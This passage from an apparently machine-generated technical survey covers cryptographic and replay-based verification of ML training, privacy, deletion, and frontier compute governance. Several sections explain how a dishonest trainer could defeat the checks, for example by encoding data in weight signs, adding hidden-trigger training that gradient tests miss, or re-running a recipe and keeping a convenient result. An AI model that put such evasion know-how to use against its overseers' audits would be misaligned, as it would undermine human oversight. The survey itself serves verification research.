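For logistic regression, every certified distance was below 0.01, and the proofs took from 13 minutes for the census data to 4.9 hours for the heart data. The circuit, which is the calculation written as elementary operations, had up to 246 times fewer AND gates than a circuit for all 1,000 passes through the data. The estimated number of multiplications, which matters for other proof systems, was at most 4.6 times lower. For support vector machines, by contrast, the certified distance exceeded 0.01 on three of the five datasets and reached 0.061 on the heart data.

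### Certifying differential privacy

Differential privacy is harder to verify because it concerns the distribution of possible models, and the verifier sees only one. Bell and colleagues prove that outside testing cannot establish it. They describe a training service that checks a small part of each dataset for a digital signature. The service trains without privacy if the signature is valid and privately otherwise. Testers without the signing key cannot produce a valid signature, so they see only private training, however many datasets they submit.

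Shamsabadi and colleagues avoid this problem by proving every step of DP-SGD, including the clipping and the noise. Bell and colleagues need far fewer checks for convex losses. They adapt phased minimisation, a method by Feldman, Koren and Talwar, which divides the n records into k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ parts. The first part has half of the records, the second a quarter, and so on. Phase i uses the nᵢ records of its own part and minimises

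Fᵢ(w) = (average loss on part i) + ‖w − wᵢ₋₁‖²/(ηᵢnᵢ)

where wᵢ₋₁ is the result of the previous phase and ηᵢ shrinks by a factor of four per phase. The company then does two things:

1. It finds a point where the gradient of Fᵢ has length at most 2L/(nᵢk), where L bounds each record's gradient.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4Lηᵢ√(ln(k/δ))/ε to every coordinate, which gives wᵢ.

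| Phase, for n = 60,000 | Records | Penalty relative to phase 1 | Noise relative to phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 8 | ¼ |
| 3 | 7,500 | 64 | 1/16 |

The early phases use most of the data but add a lot of noise. The later phases partly correct for this noise, while staying closer to the previous result and adding less noise. The final model's expected excess loss on new data is within a very slowly growing factor of the best possible for private convex training.

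The penalty gives Fᵢ a curvature of at least 2/(ηᵢnᵢ). Replacing one record in part i therefore shifts the minimiser by at most Lηᵢ, by the bound on how far a minimiser moves, and Bell and colleagues allow for 2Lηᵢ. Stopping early leaves each of the two models within Lηᵢ/k of its minimiser, so the allowance for the distance between them is 2Lηᵢ + 2Lηᵢ/k. The noise is scaled to a shift of 4Lηᵢ, so this phase uses (½ + 1/(2k))ε of the privacy budget.

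If the company is honest, the other phases do not use the record. But many points pass the gradient test, and a dishonest company could choose one that depends on the record, for example by encoding it in the last digits of the weights. The proof therefore adds ε/(2k) for each of the other k − 1 phases, which brings the total to ε. The paper's description of the interactive protocol gives the threshold as 2L/nᵢ, without the k. With that threshold and 16 phases, the same argument would guarantee only 8.5ε.

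Every record belongs to one phase, so the verifier checks n gradients in total, no matter how many steps training took. It also checks dk noise values, which is 12,544 for a model with 784 parameters and 16 phases. The company and the verifier both contribute random bits to each noise value, so neither can control it.

Bell and colleagues' method took about 3 hours on a laptop to verify a logistic regression trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, compared with about 100 hours for the method of Shamsabadi and colleagues. The earlier method needed 4,096 × 55 = 225,280 gradients. Bell and colleagues misprint this as 255,280 and report a more than fourfold reduction, but the correct reduction is 3.75-fold.

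The comparison of times also favours the new method, because the earlier experiment used 3,969 features per image and the new one used 784. Shamsabadi and colleagues report 0.324 seconds per gradient for 1,024 features. Scaled to 784 features, their 225,280 gradients would take about 15.5 hours, so the difference would be about fivefold.

Training itself took less than 20 seconds. In a few phases, the optimiser did not reach the required gradient length within 100 steps, so Bell and colleagues raised the reported ε. Their implementation convinces only the verifier who takes part. They also propose a public version, which would draw the verifier's random bits from a trusted public source so that anyone could check the record of the exchange.

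### Certifying deletion

The same approach can show that a company has deleted a record from a strongly convex model. The company must commit to the full dataset before it learns which records to delete. It then proves that the gradient on the remaining data has length at most Δ and that the company added the required noise. Before noise is added, a retrained model that passes the same test is at most 2Δ/λ from the company's model. With Δ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this distance is 0.002, and noise of about 0.01 per coordinate hides it for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

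The verifier checks one gradient for each remaining record and one noise value for each parameter. It does not need to know whether the company updated the old model or trained a new one. As printed, Bell and colleagues' paper specifies twice as much noise for training as for deletion, but the two amounts must match. Otherwise, someone could tell from the size of the noise that a deletion took place.

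### The same test on a network

Both papers limit their methods to convex losses. Tan and colleagues write that for neural networks "our techniques cannot apply", and Bell and colleagues suggest using theirs only to fine-tune a network's last layer. The earlier two-parameter network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 shows why. Its gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), is zero along the whole curve of minimisers and also at (0, 0), where the untrained network predicts zero for every input.

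Adding an L2 penalty does not fix the test. Standard L2 regularisation makes a loss strongly convex only if the loss is already convex, although Tan and colleagues remark that it does so for virtually all loss functions in machine learning. With λ = 0.1, the network's gradient at the origin is still zero, so a company could "prove" that the untrained network is at the unique minimiser, when there are actually two minimisers, each about 1.34 away.

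| What a small gradient shows for a strongly convex loss | Counterexample in the network with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| The model is close to a reference model that the data determine | (0.95, 0.95) and (−0.95, −0.95) both pass and are 2.7 apart |
| The model predicts almost as well as the best one | The origin passes and predicts zero for every input |
| Other data can hardly have affected the model | The origin passes for every possible dataset |

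The last row needs some care even for a convex loss, because the gradient test does not show which data the company used. It shows only that any other data left the model within the certified distance of the optimum. For a network, the test gives no such guarantee. Suppose a company secretly adds images that teach the network to react to a hidden pattern. If the network still fits the committed images perfectly under squared error, the unpenalised gradient on those images is zero, so the test cannot detect the extra training.

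The company could also prove that the training loss is low, which would rule out the untrained network. This check would not rule out the hidden pattern or determine which minimiser the company chose.

That choice is enough to defeat the privacy and deletion proofs. A company could release the model near (0.95, 0.95) if a certain person's record is in the data and the one near (−0.95, −0.95) if it is not. Both models make the same predictions and pass the gradient test, but noise of 0.01 does not hide the signs of the weights. After a deletion request, the company could keep the old signs and still pass the test. Larger networks can carry more information this way. The order of the 10 hidden units in a single layer could encode 21 bits about the training data.

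### Certifying flatness instead of distance

For deep networks, Tan, Gascón and colleagues certify a different property in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026). They point out that a small average gradient can hide large gradients on individual examples that cancel out. If 50,000 examples each have a gradient of length 10 and the average is zero, the gradient on a random batch of 16 still has a root-mean-square length of about 2.5. This cancellation does not matter for a strongly convex loss, because the distance bound uses only the average gradient. In a network, Tan and colleagues associate it with memorised examples and hidden triggers.

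To compute directional sharpness, one starts from the trained model and takes a few steps of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat regions of the loss, using a small random batch for each step. Directional sharpness is how much the squared gradient length, relative to the batch's loss, fluctuates from step to step. Large fluctuations suggest that the model is in or near a sharp region.

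To test it, they trained pairs of image classifiers with nearly equal measured accuracy, one sound and one faulty. Each ratio in the table is the sound model's value divided by the faulty model's, so a ratio near 1 means the measure does not distinguish the two models. The scaled gradient is the full gradient with each component multiplied by the size of the corresponding weight.

| Fault | Ratio for the scaled gradient | Ratio for directional sharpness |
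|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training labels are wrong | 0.991 | 0.177 |
| Network relies on a coloured square tied to the label | 0.963 | 0.084 |
| 1% of the training images plant a hidden trigger | 0.587 | 0.061 |

Each row compares only one pair of networks. In a broader test with 1,152 networks, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier measure tested.

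Proving this measure for VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, would take an estimated 89 minutes, while proving all 150 passes of its training would take an estimated 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. The estimates are extrapolated from the step-by-step method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

The proof prevents a company from misreporting the measure for its committed data, but Tan and colleagues rely on experiments to link the measure to performance on new data. A low value also does not limit the distance between two networks, so the measure cannot replace the gradient test in a proof of privacy or deletion.

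## Verifying how a deep network was trained

The gradient test needs only the finished model and its data, because a strongly convex loss has a single minimum. A deep network's loss has no such unique minimum to check against. A verifier can instead repeat parts of the training run or require a cryptographic proof of every step. Alternatively, the verifier can accept a proof of some property of the finished weights, which takes much less work but establishes much less about the training.

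### The same weights from different data

The weights alone cannot show which data a company used, because different datasets can produce the same weights even when each dataset determines a unique optimum. For example, the earlier datasets {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} have the same mean, so minimising squared error gives the same model for both.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove from the weights that a company removed a data point, because training with or without it could have produced the same weights. A claim of deletion must therefore be about the training procedure the company ran. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suspect that several training paths can pass through the same weights in deep networks too, though they leave the proof to later work. Evidence about the data therefore has to come from a record of the training run.

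### Replaying parts of a run

Jia and colleagues designed such a record, mainly so that the owner of a stolen model could show who had trained it, or a contractor could show that it had done the work its client paid for. During training, the trainer stores:

- the weights after every k steps;
- the list of examples in each batch, with a hash of the data (a short code that changes if the data change);
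- the settings, such as the learning rate.

The verifier loads one stored checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This tests only whether each checkpoint follows from the one before, so it requires neither convexity nor convergence. To save computation, the verifier replays only the few segments of each pass through the data in which the weights moved furthest.

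The verifier must separately run a statistical test of whether the starting weights look like draws from the declared random distribution. Otherwise someone could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a random start. In experiments, a 20-layer image classifier failed this test after about seven training steps, and a 50-layer one failed after a single step. If a run starts from a pre-trained model, that model needs a proof as well.

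Replay gives the training data little privacy, because a verifier that repeats 1% of each pass sees about 87% of the examples over 200 passes. Later research found that some replay schemes accept forged records.

### Why honest replays disagree

An honest replay rarely reproduces the stored weights exactly, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between processor models and even between two runs on the same machine.

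With a strongly convex loss, these errors would stay small. Suppose rounding moves the weights by at most e at each step, and differences grow or shrink by the factors in the earlier stability bounds. If each step multiplies existing differences by at most 0.99, two runs never drift more than 100e apart. If each step can multiply those differences by 1.1, as in the non-convex case, the bound is about 138,000e after 100 steps.

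Jia and colleagues measured the drift in a real network by repeating training with the same starting weights and batches. The table gives the results for the 20-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. Distances are scaled so that 1 is the distance between two networks trained independently, with different starting weights and batches.

| What the verifier repeats | Distance from the stored weights |
|---|---|
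| A single step | 0.001 |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic setting | 0.569 |

Rounding alone made two runs of the same recipe diverge almost as much as a new random seed would have. The deterministic setting slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and it did not help with the 50-layer network.

A verifier therefore replays short segments, so that errors have little time to grow, and accepts any result within a tolerance. The tolerance must be larger than the largest honest error over a segment and well below 1 on this scale. For these classifiers, it was enough to save the weights once per pass through the data, which developers commonly do already.

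### Setting the tolerance by measurement

A single distance is a crude test, because a large change to a few weights may hardly affect it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with limits on the differences between gradients. A client hires a contractor to fine-tune a model, and publishes the starting model, data, settings, random seed and limits before the work begins. The contractor trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals (every 2,000 steps, for example), and publishes hashes of them all. After the hashes are published, a random draw selects the segments that a committee will replay.

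Each committee member computes a gradient twice on the same batch, once at the weights from the replay and once at the contractor's checkpoint, and takes the difference in every coordinate. To learn how large these differences get in honest training, the client or a calibration service runs a few segments in advance, replays them on several kinds of processor, and records the largest difference in each coordinate. The limits are 23 percentiles of these values, multiplied by a safety factor of three. In an audit, each of the same percentiles, such as the median or the 95th, must stay below its limit for both absolute and relative differences.

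Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten processor models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. Even without the safety factor, at most 0.433% of 3,000 honest steps exceeded limits set from the preceding 100 steps, across language, image and image-generation models. They also tried four kinds of misconduct, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or secretly computing at lower precision. Every instance produced differences above the limits, typically thousands of times the limit or more. In a further test, they chose 100 predictions of a language model that were easy to change. An attacker who knew the limits and stayed within them changed none of these predictions, compared with 86 when there were no limits.

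An honest contractor can fail an audit if the training data differ from the data used to calibrate the limits. Even with the safety factor, limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments when the contractor trained on general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 segments would fail an honest contractor about 24% of the time, far above the 0.5% per audit that Su and colleagues assume when they calculate penalties. Calibrating on the actual training data avoids this problem. Limits calibrated on the instruction data rejected no honest segments when the contractor trained on the mathematics problems.

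Auditing 5% of the segments adds an estimated 14.3% to the computation for a modelled run of a million steps that trains 25 million of a model's four billion parameters. The contractor stores 46 gigabytes of checkpoints, compared with 91 terabytes if it saved every step. A contractor that cheats in one of the 500 segments has a 5% chance of being caught, so the scheme also requires a deposit that the contractor loses if it fails an audit. The protection depends on this deposit, on honest calibration and on an honest majority in the committee, whose members see the data.

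### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer's own machines. A program running alongside training records a hash of every batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after each update. Each entry depends on the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The program also replays a random 1% of the updates during training.

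The program computes the fingerprint of a weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, which is fast enough to do at every step. Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves the fingerprint intact almost surely must alter many weights at once, so nobody can swap in a model with a few edited weights between two recorded updates.

A verifier can use the finished record to check whether a given passage was in the training data. This would let a developer show, for example, that a model never trained on the questions of a public benchmark. However, the check matches exact text, so it would miss a paraphrased question.

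The protection is statistical because the program replays so few updates. A single undeclared update escapes the replays with probability 99%, but the probability that all such updates escape falls to 37% for 100 updates and 0.7% for 500. In the experiments, detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system almost always caught data tampering at levels that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes detection easier because the tampering affects many updates.

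Recording the training of a two-billion-parameter language model on two processors made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. This speed depends on the engineering assumption that the trainer, who controls the machine, cannot copy, modify or imitate the obfuscated program that signs the records. A general-purpose cryptographic proof system could replace that program, but Liu and Sharma chose the program for speed.

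### Proving every step in zero knowledge

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a committee or a signing program, and they keep the data secret. Kaizen, the 2024 system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, turns each training step into a list of equations covering the network's predictions, the gradient and the weight update. The company proves that its committed data and weights satisfy all of them. A cheating company has at most about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing at the security level Tan and colleagues used to estimate overhead for directional sharpness.

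Checking a Kaizen proof takes 0.13 seconds, but producing one takes 882 seconds for each training step of VGG-11, a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a full training run would take more than 13 years. This estimate assumes 150 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 16, which takes 468,750 steps. The last five passes use sharpness-aware minimisation, which doubles the work per step, so the total is equivalent to 484,375 ordinary steps.

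The overview *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is a more practical target because a company can leave a large base model fixed and train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. A system called VeriLoRA proves one such training step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours. Newer methods can also combine the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the run.

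*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the data to the proof. The company commits to a policy that states which sources are allowed and how much it may take from each. If it uses a disallowed example, exceeds a quota, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting, it cannot produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability. The verifier learns that the company followed the policy, but not which examples it used.

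These proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they avoid the rounding noise that a verifier must tolerate when replaying training. But they verify a different calculation from the one a graphics processor normally performs. Companies train with floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds as it goes, and must convert the model to fixed-point numbers for the proof. A proof of the converted calculation establishes only approximately what the ordinary run did.

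### Proving something about the finished model

A buyer or regulator may care less about the training run than about what the model can do. zkLLMPoT, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, replaces the proof of the run with something like a supervised examination:

1. The auditor states what it will measure and which values it will accept.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
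3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
4. The company proves the loss of the committed weights on those texts, without revealing the weights.

The order matters because a company that knew the texts in advance could train on them. The test can detect specialised training. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, a drop far larger than the rounding in the proof.

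The company proves one evaluation of the network, however many steps training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for the operations they covered, plus a one-time 138 to 206 seconds to commit to the weights. Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate timings on synthetic numbers, so they leave out some of what a complete proof for a real model would require.

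The proof does not establish what data or method was used in training. A company could pass with weights it had copied from someone else, or with a model trained on data it had promised not to use. The auditor can ask for the loss on a private document, and a very low value would suggest that the model had memorised it. But an ordinary value would not show that the document was left out of training, since models do not memorise everything they train on.

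A certificate of directional sharpness establishes the sharpness value for the committed weights and dataset, but not that the company trained the model on that dataset. Tan and colleagues also assume that some outside check prevents the company from inventing or altering the dataset.

Under the theory's assumptions, which include a form of the PL condition, the expected squared sharpness provably stays bounded if the model is near a minimum from which sharpness-aware training does not escape. Exponential growth therefore shows that the minimum is unstable, but a low value over five or ten steps is only consistent with stability and does not prove it. In one comparison, a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation scored 1.1 on the measure and had a gap of 0.205 between its test and training losses. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 5.7 and had a gap of 0.273.

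### Trust and the choice of seed

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Reported cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | The sampled segments follow the declared training, within measured limits | 14.3% more computation in a modelled fine-tuning run | Most of the committee, honest calibration and the effect of penalties |
| Training Witnesses | The run used the recorded data and procedure, unless sampling missed a deviation | Up to 19% more time at 2 billion parameters | A signing program on the trainer's machine |
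| Kaizen | Every step follows the declared algorithm on the committed data | 882 seconds per step at 10 million parameters | Cryptographic assumptions |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed weights have the stated loss on the auditor's texts | 41–59 seconds for the covered operations at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | Cryptographic assumptions and a good choice of texts |
| Directional sharpness | The committed weights and data give the stated value | An estimated 89 minutes at 10 million parameters | Cryptographic assumptions, authentic data and the experimental link to performance |

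If training reached a unique optimum, it would produce the same model whichever seed the company chose. Without a unique optimum, the seed can change the model, so the rules have to fix the seed before the company can find out what it produces. In OVIG, the client publishes the seed with the task. In the method of Shamsabadi and colleagues, the company and the verifier jointly draw it.

Rounding partly undoes this remedy for replay. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, two runs with the same starting weights and batches ended almost as far apart as two unrelated runs, and both would pass a segment-by-segment replay. A company could therefore run the agreed recipe several times and keep the most convenient result. Exact arithmetic prevents this, because the data, settings and seed then determine the weights.

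The proofs about finished models let the company choose freely among networks with the same loss on the auditor's texts, even though two such networks can disagree about a particular loan applicant.

### Checking rules on large training runs

Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments use records of this kind to enforce rules on the largest AI training runs. Chips in data centres would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were processing, and developers would keep records of their runs. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check, partly by replaying the training, that the records account for the fingerprints. They would also track the sale of advanced chips so that nobody could assemble a large unmonitored supply.

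Current rules don't include a way to verify how a network was trained. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but regulators rely on developers to report the figure. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for long training runs with billions of parameters, and Baker and colleagues later estimated that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

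In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2% and 10%. The developer commits to the data, starting weights and architecture in advance, and publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables independently record the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent records for a run that never took place. Most steps need no proof, but when an auditor challenges one, the developer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the published hashes.

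The design relies on deterministic training, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same numbers. Determinism slows training much less now than it did when Jia and colleagues ran their experiments. On a seven-billion-parameter model spread over eight processors, it added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time. It remains difficult when several processors share the work of a single layer, where making communication deterministic can reduce its speed by 64% to 89%. The design also needs a lot of storage. Keeping the weights from just 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 81 terabytes.

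Nobody has yet built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning after pre-training, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include some of the largest current models.

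The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, has published a similar plan, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It also combines network taps with random checks of committed records, but its order of preference is different. Its first choice is to repeat the sampled calculations on isolated machines that cannot leak the developer's secrets, and zero-knowledge proofs are the alternative if they mature.

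Special hardware could instead provide evidence of how a network was trained. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a processor works on it, and the processor signs a statement about the program it ran. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), this requires trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Current versions are also typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

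Under some agreements, inspectors might need to verify only that a data centre is *not* training a frontier model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for this case that test for a property called compartmentalization. The paper argues that answering users' requests naturally has this property and that frontier training necessarily lacks it. An inspector could then rule out a prohibited run without seeing confidential information, and the data centre could continue to serve its users.

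## Ways to give a network a unique optimum again

Another approach is to keep the original theorems and change the model so that its training loss is strongly convex. A company can train only the last layer or replace the network with a linear approximation. For some small networks, it can also rewrite training as a convex problem, although this does not always make the optimum unique. Some theorists instead leave the network unchanged and replace strong convexity with a weaker condition.

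### Training only the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. With all the earlier layers frozen, each input becomes a fixed list of features, and training the last layer on those features with an L2 penalty is ordinary regularised logistic regression. The deletion certificates, influence estimates, privacy bounds and optimum-vicinity test for that problem apply to the last layer with their proofs unchanged.

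Guo and colleagues tested deletion in this setting:

| Task | Frozen network | Time to delete | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene photographs (1 million) | Image network trained on a billion Instagram photos, then on ImageNet | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| House numbers | Small network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

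Without the noise that deletion requires, the film-review classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, which matched earlier competitive systems. Freezing can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) adapted ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, to a range of image tasks. Training only the last layer gave a median test error 71% higher than training the whole network. If full training misclassified 10% of the images, an error 71% higher would be 17.1%.

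These guarantees don't cover the data used to train the frozen layers. Suppose a clinic calculates the mean c of 100 patients' readings and freezes it. It then trains a correction b on readings from a second site and predicts c + b there. Ann's reading of 10 is in both datasets, and the other 99 readings in the first add up to −10, so c is 0. When Ann asks for deletion, the clinic removes her reading from the second dataset and recalculates b exactly, so the certificate for b holds with ε = 0. But c is still 0, when without Ann's reading it would have been −10/99, or about −0.101. Anyone who knows c and the other 99 readings can still work out that hers was 10.

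Someone whose photo was in both the set of a billion Instagram photos and the set of scene photos would be in Ann's position. Guo and colleagues call the Instagram dataset public and assume that nobody will ask for deletion from it.

Differential privacy can cover both datasets. Guo and colleagues prove that if private training of the frozen layers guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) and deletion from the last layer guarantees (ε₂, δ₂), the whole system guarantees (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). They tested this on house numbers, with support for ten deletions and a total ε of about 0.1. The combined system reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The last layer needs much less noise and can partly correct for noisy features.

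*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker use of the last layer. It trains the whole network as usual but calculates influence scores only for the last layer, where the calculation is convex. The scores determine how strongly it unlearns each record. The method assumes that the features are stable and only weakly linked to the last layer. Since the deleted records also helped train those features, the scores cannot certify deletion.

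### Linearising the network

Linearisation allows every layer to adapt. Let f(x; w) be the network's output and w₀ its pre-trained weights. The linearised network is

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀)

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The output is linear in w but still a complicated, non-linear function of x. With half the squared error on each example and a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², the total loss is quadratic, and its unique minimiser is

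w* = w₀ + (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ(y − f₀)

Here each row of J is the gradient for one training example, y lists the targets and f₀ lists the pre-trained network's predictions.

The approximation is good when training moves the weights only slightly. In the earlier network that predicts abx, linearising at (1, 1) replaces ab with a + b − 1, which is off by (a − 1)(b − 1). Fitting the linearised model to a target of 1.1 at x = 1 with a negligible penalty moves the weights to (1.05, 1.05), where the original network predicts 1.1025. Fitting it to a target of 3 moves them to (2, 2), where the original network predicts 4.

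If a company deploys the linearised network itself, the theorems hold exactly, even if it approximates the original network poorly. The company only needs to check how well the linearised network predicts. Achille and colleagues found that an earlier linearisation method had a median error 47% higher than full fine-tuning. They reduced the gap to 12% by using squared error instead of the usual classification loss, an activation whose slope is never zero, and the K-FAC approximation of curvature to adjust the training steps.

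The curvature adjustment matters because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. Achille and colleagues found that ordinary training reduced the ratio of largest to smallest curvature in one network from about 1,482 to 180 by moving the network to a different region. Training a linearised network can't reduce this ratio, so the training algorithm has to compensate for it.

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues used linearisation for deletion in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020). They trained ordinary "core" weights on data that nobody will ask to delete, then trained linear "user" weights on everything else. Setting the user weights to zero deletes all the user data at once.

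Deleting only some records requires a Newton step, which is exact for a quadratic loss, but the Hessian is too large to store. Golatkar and colleagues instead find the step v by minimising

½vᵀHv − gᵀv

where H and g are the Hessian and gradient on the remaining data. The L2 penalty makes this problem strongly convex too, and its unique minimiser is H⁻¹g. They approximate it with a few passes of stochastic gradient descent, subtract the result from the user weights, and add noise to hide the error. Two or three passes are enough, compared with 50 for retraining, so each request is 16 to 25 times faster.

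The experiments used ResNet-50 but linearised only its final layers. After ten deletion requests that together removed 10% of the training images, the model matched a retrained one on several tests, including one of how quickly it could relearn the deleted images.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It bounds the mutual information between the deleted data and the weights, which is an average over possible outcomes, while (ε, δ)-indistinguishability holds for every dataset. Part of the bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ²/β² per step, where μ is the strength of the penalty and β is the smoothness constant. With μ = 0.0005, the value used for several datasets, and β = 1, halving that part would take about 2.8 million steps. The choice of two or three passes is therefore based on measurements.

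Later work extended the method. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses networks of this kind on CIFAR-10, with a substitute dataset instead of the original training data. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) linearises transformers and reports competitive results after fine-tuning. It also combines models trained on separate shards of data. Because the output is linear in the weights, averaging the models' weights gives the same predictions as averaging their outputs. A company could therefore get the same exact deletion as SISA training but run one network per prediction instead of 20.

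### Infinitely wide networks

When a network's layers are very wide, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled random starting weights, the linearised network describes training exactly. The trained function then depends on the architecture only through the neural tangent kernel

Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x; w)ᵀ∇f(x′; w)]

where the average is over starting weights. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this to calculate exactly whether an attacker who changes training labels can flip a prediction.

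They train with the loss of a support vector machine. In the infinite-width limit, the network then predicts the class of an input t from the sign of

Σ yᵢαᵢQ(t, xᵢ)

where yᵢ = ±1 are the training labels. The numbers αᵢ lie between 0 and a constant C and solve a convex problem. Several choices of α may be optimal, but they all give the same predictions, because the support vector machine's loss is strongly convex in the function it learns.

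Certifying a prediction requires finding the most damaging set of labels, and each set leads to a different trained model. Because training is convex, a set of equations and inequalities holds only at its optimum. Sabanayagam and colleagues use these conditions in place of the training run. With m labelled examples, this gives a mixed-integer problem with 3m yes-or-no variables. For each example, one variable represents the label and two record whether αᵢ is at either end of its range. If the lowest possible margin is positive, no permitted attack can flip the prediction, and if it is negative, some attack can. In an ordinary network, similar conditions would also hold at saddle points and poor local minima, so replacing training with them would not be exact.

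Their experiments classify the nodes of graphs, where labels are scarce. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML dataset with 20 labelled nodes, 79.1% of the most robust graph network's predictions were correct and certified against one changed label, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the graph. With four changed labels, no graph network had any certified predictions if the attacker could choose a different set of labels to change for each test node. If the attacker had to use the same changes for all test nodes, more than 40% of predictions remained certified for each graph network compared.

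All these results are for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has width w, its output differs from the kernel prediction by an amount of order ln(w)/√w, with high probability. Increasing the width from a thousand to a million reduces this error only about 16-fold. The search also limits the method to graphs about the size of the small benchmarks Cora-ML and Citeseer.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same approach to certify wide networks against another attack, changed input features, though the certificates are not exact.

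The kernel leaves out much of what makes networks useful. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) point out in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that hidden units in this regime hardly move from their starting values, so they do not learn new features.

### Rewriting training as a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen found an exact convex version of training for networks of finite width. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

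f(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, uⱼᵀx)

trained with squared error and weight decay (λ/2)Σ(‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ²). Each hidden unit is active for some training examples and inactive for the others. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit is linear on the training data.

Let X be the matrix of training inputs, and let D₁, …, D_P be diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, one for every pattern that some unit could produce. The convex problem is to minimise

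½‖Σ DᵢX(vᵢ − qᵢ) − y‖² + λ Σ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

where linear constraints require each vᵢ and qᵢ to produce its own pattern. Nonzero vᵢ become units with positive output weights, and nonzero qᵢ become units with negative ones. The lengths are not squared because a unit can trade a larger u for a smaller a without changing its output. For a given output, the lowest value of ½(‖u‖² + a²) is ‖u‖·|a|.

If the hidden layer is wide enough, and n + 1 units always suffice for n examples, both problems have the same lowest value. A solution of the convex problem can then be converted into an optimal network. The conversion costs no accuracy on the training objective, but the convex problem can be enormous. For n examples with r independent features, the number of patterns is at most

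P ≤ 2 Σ C(n−1, k), for k from 0 to r−1

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1.

| Examples | Features | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
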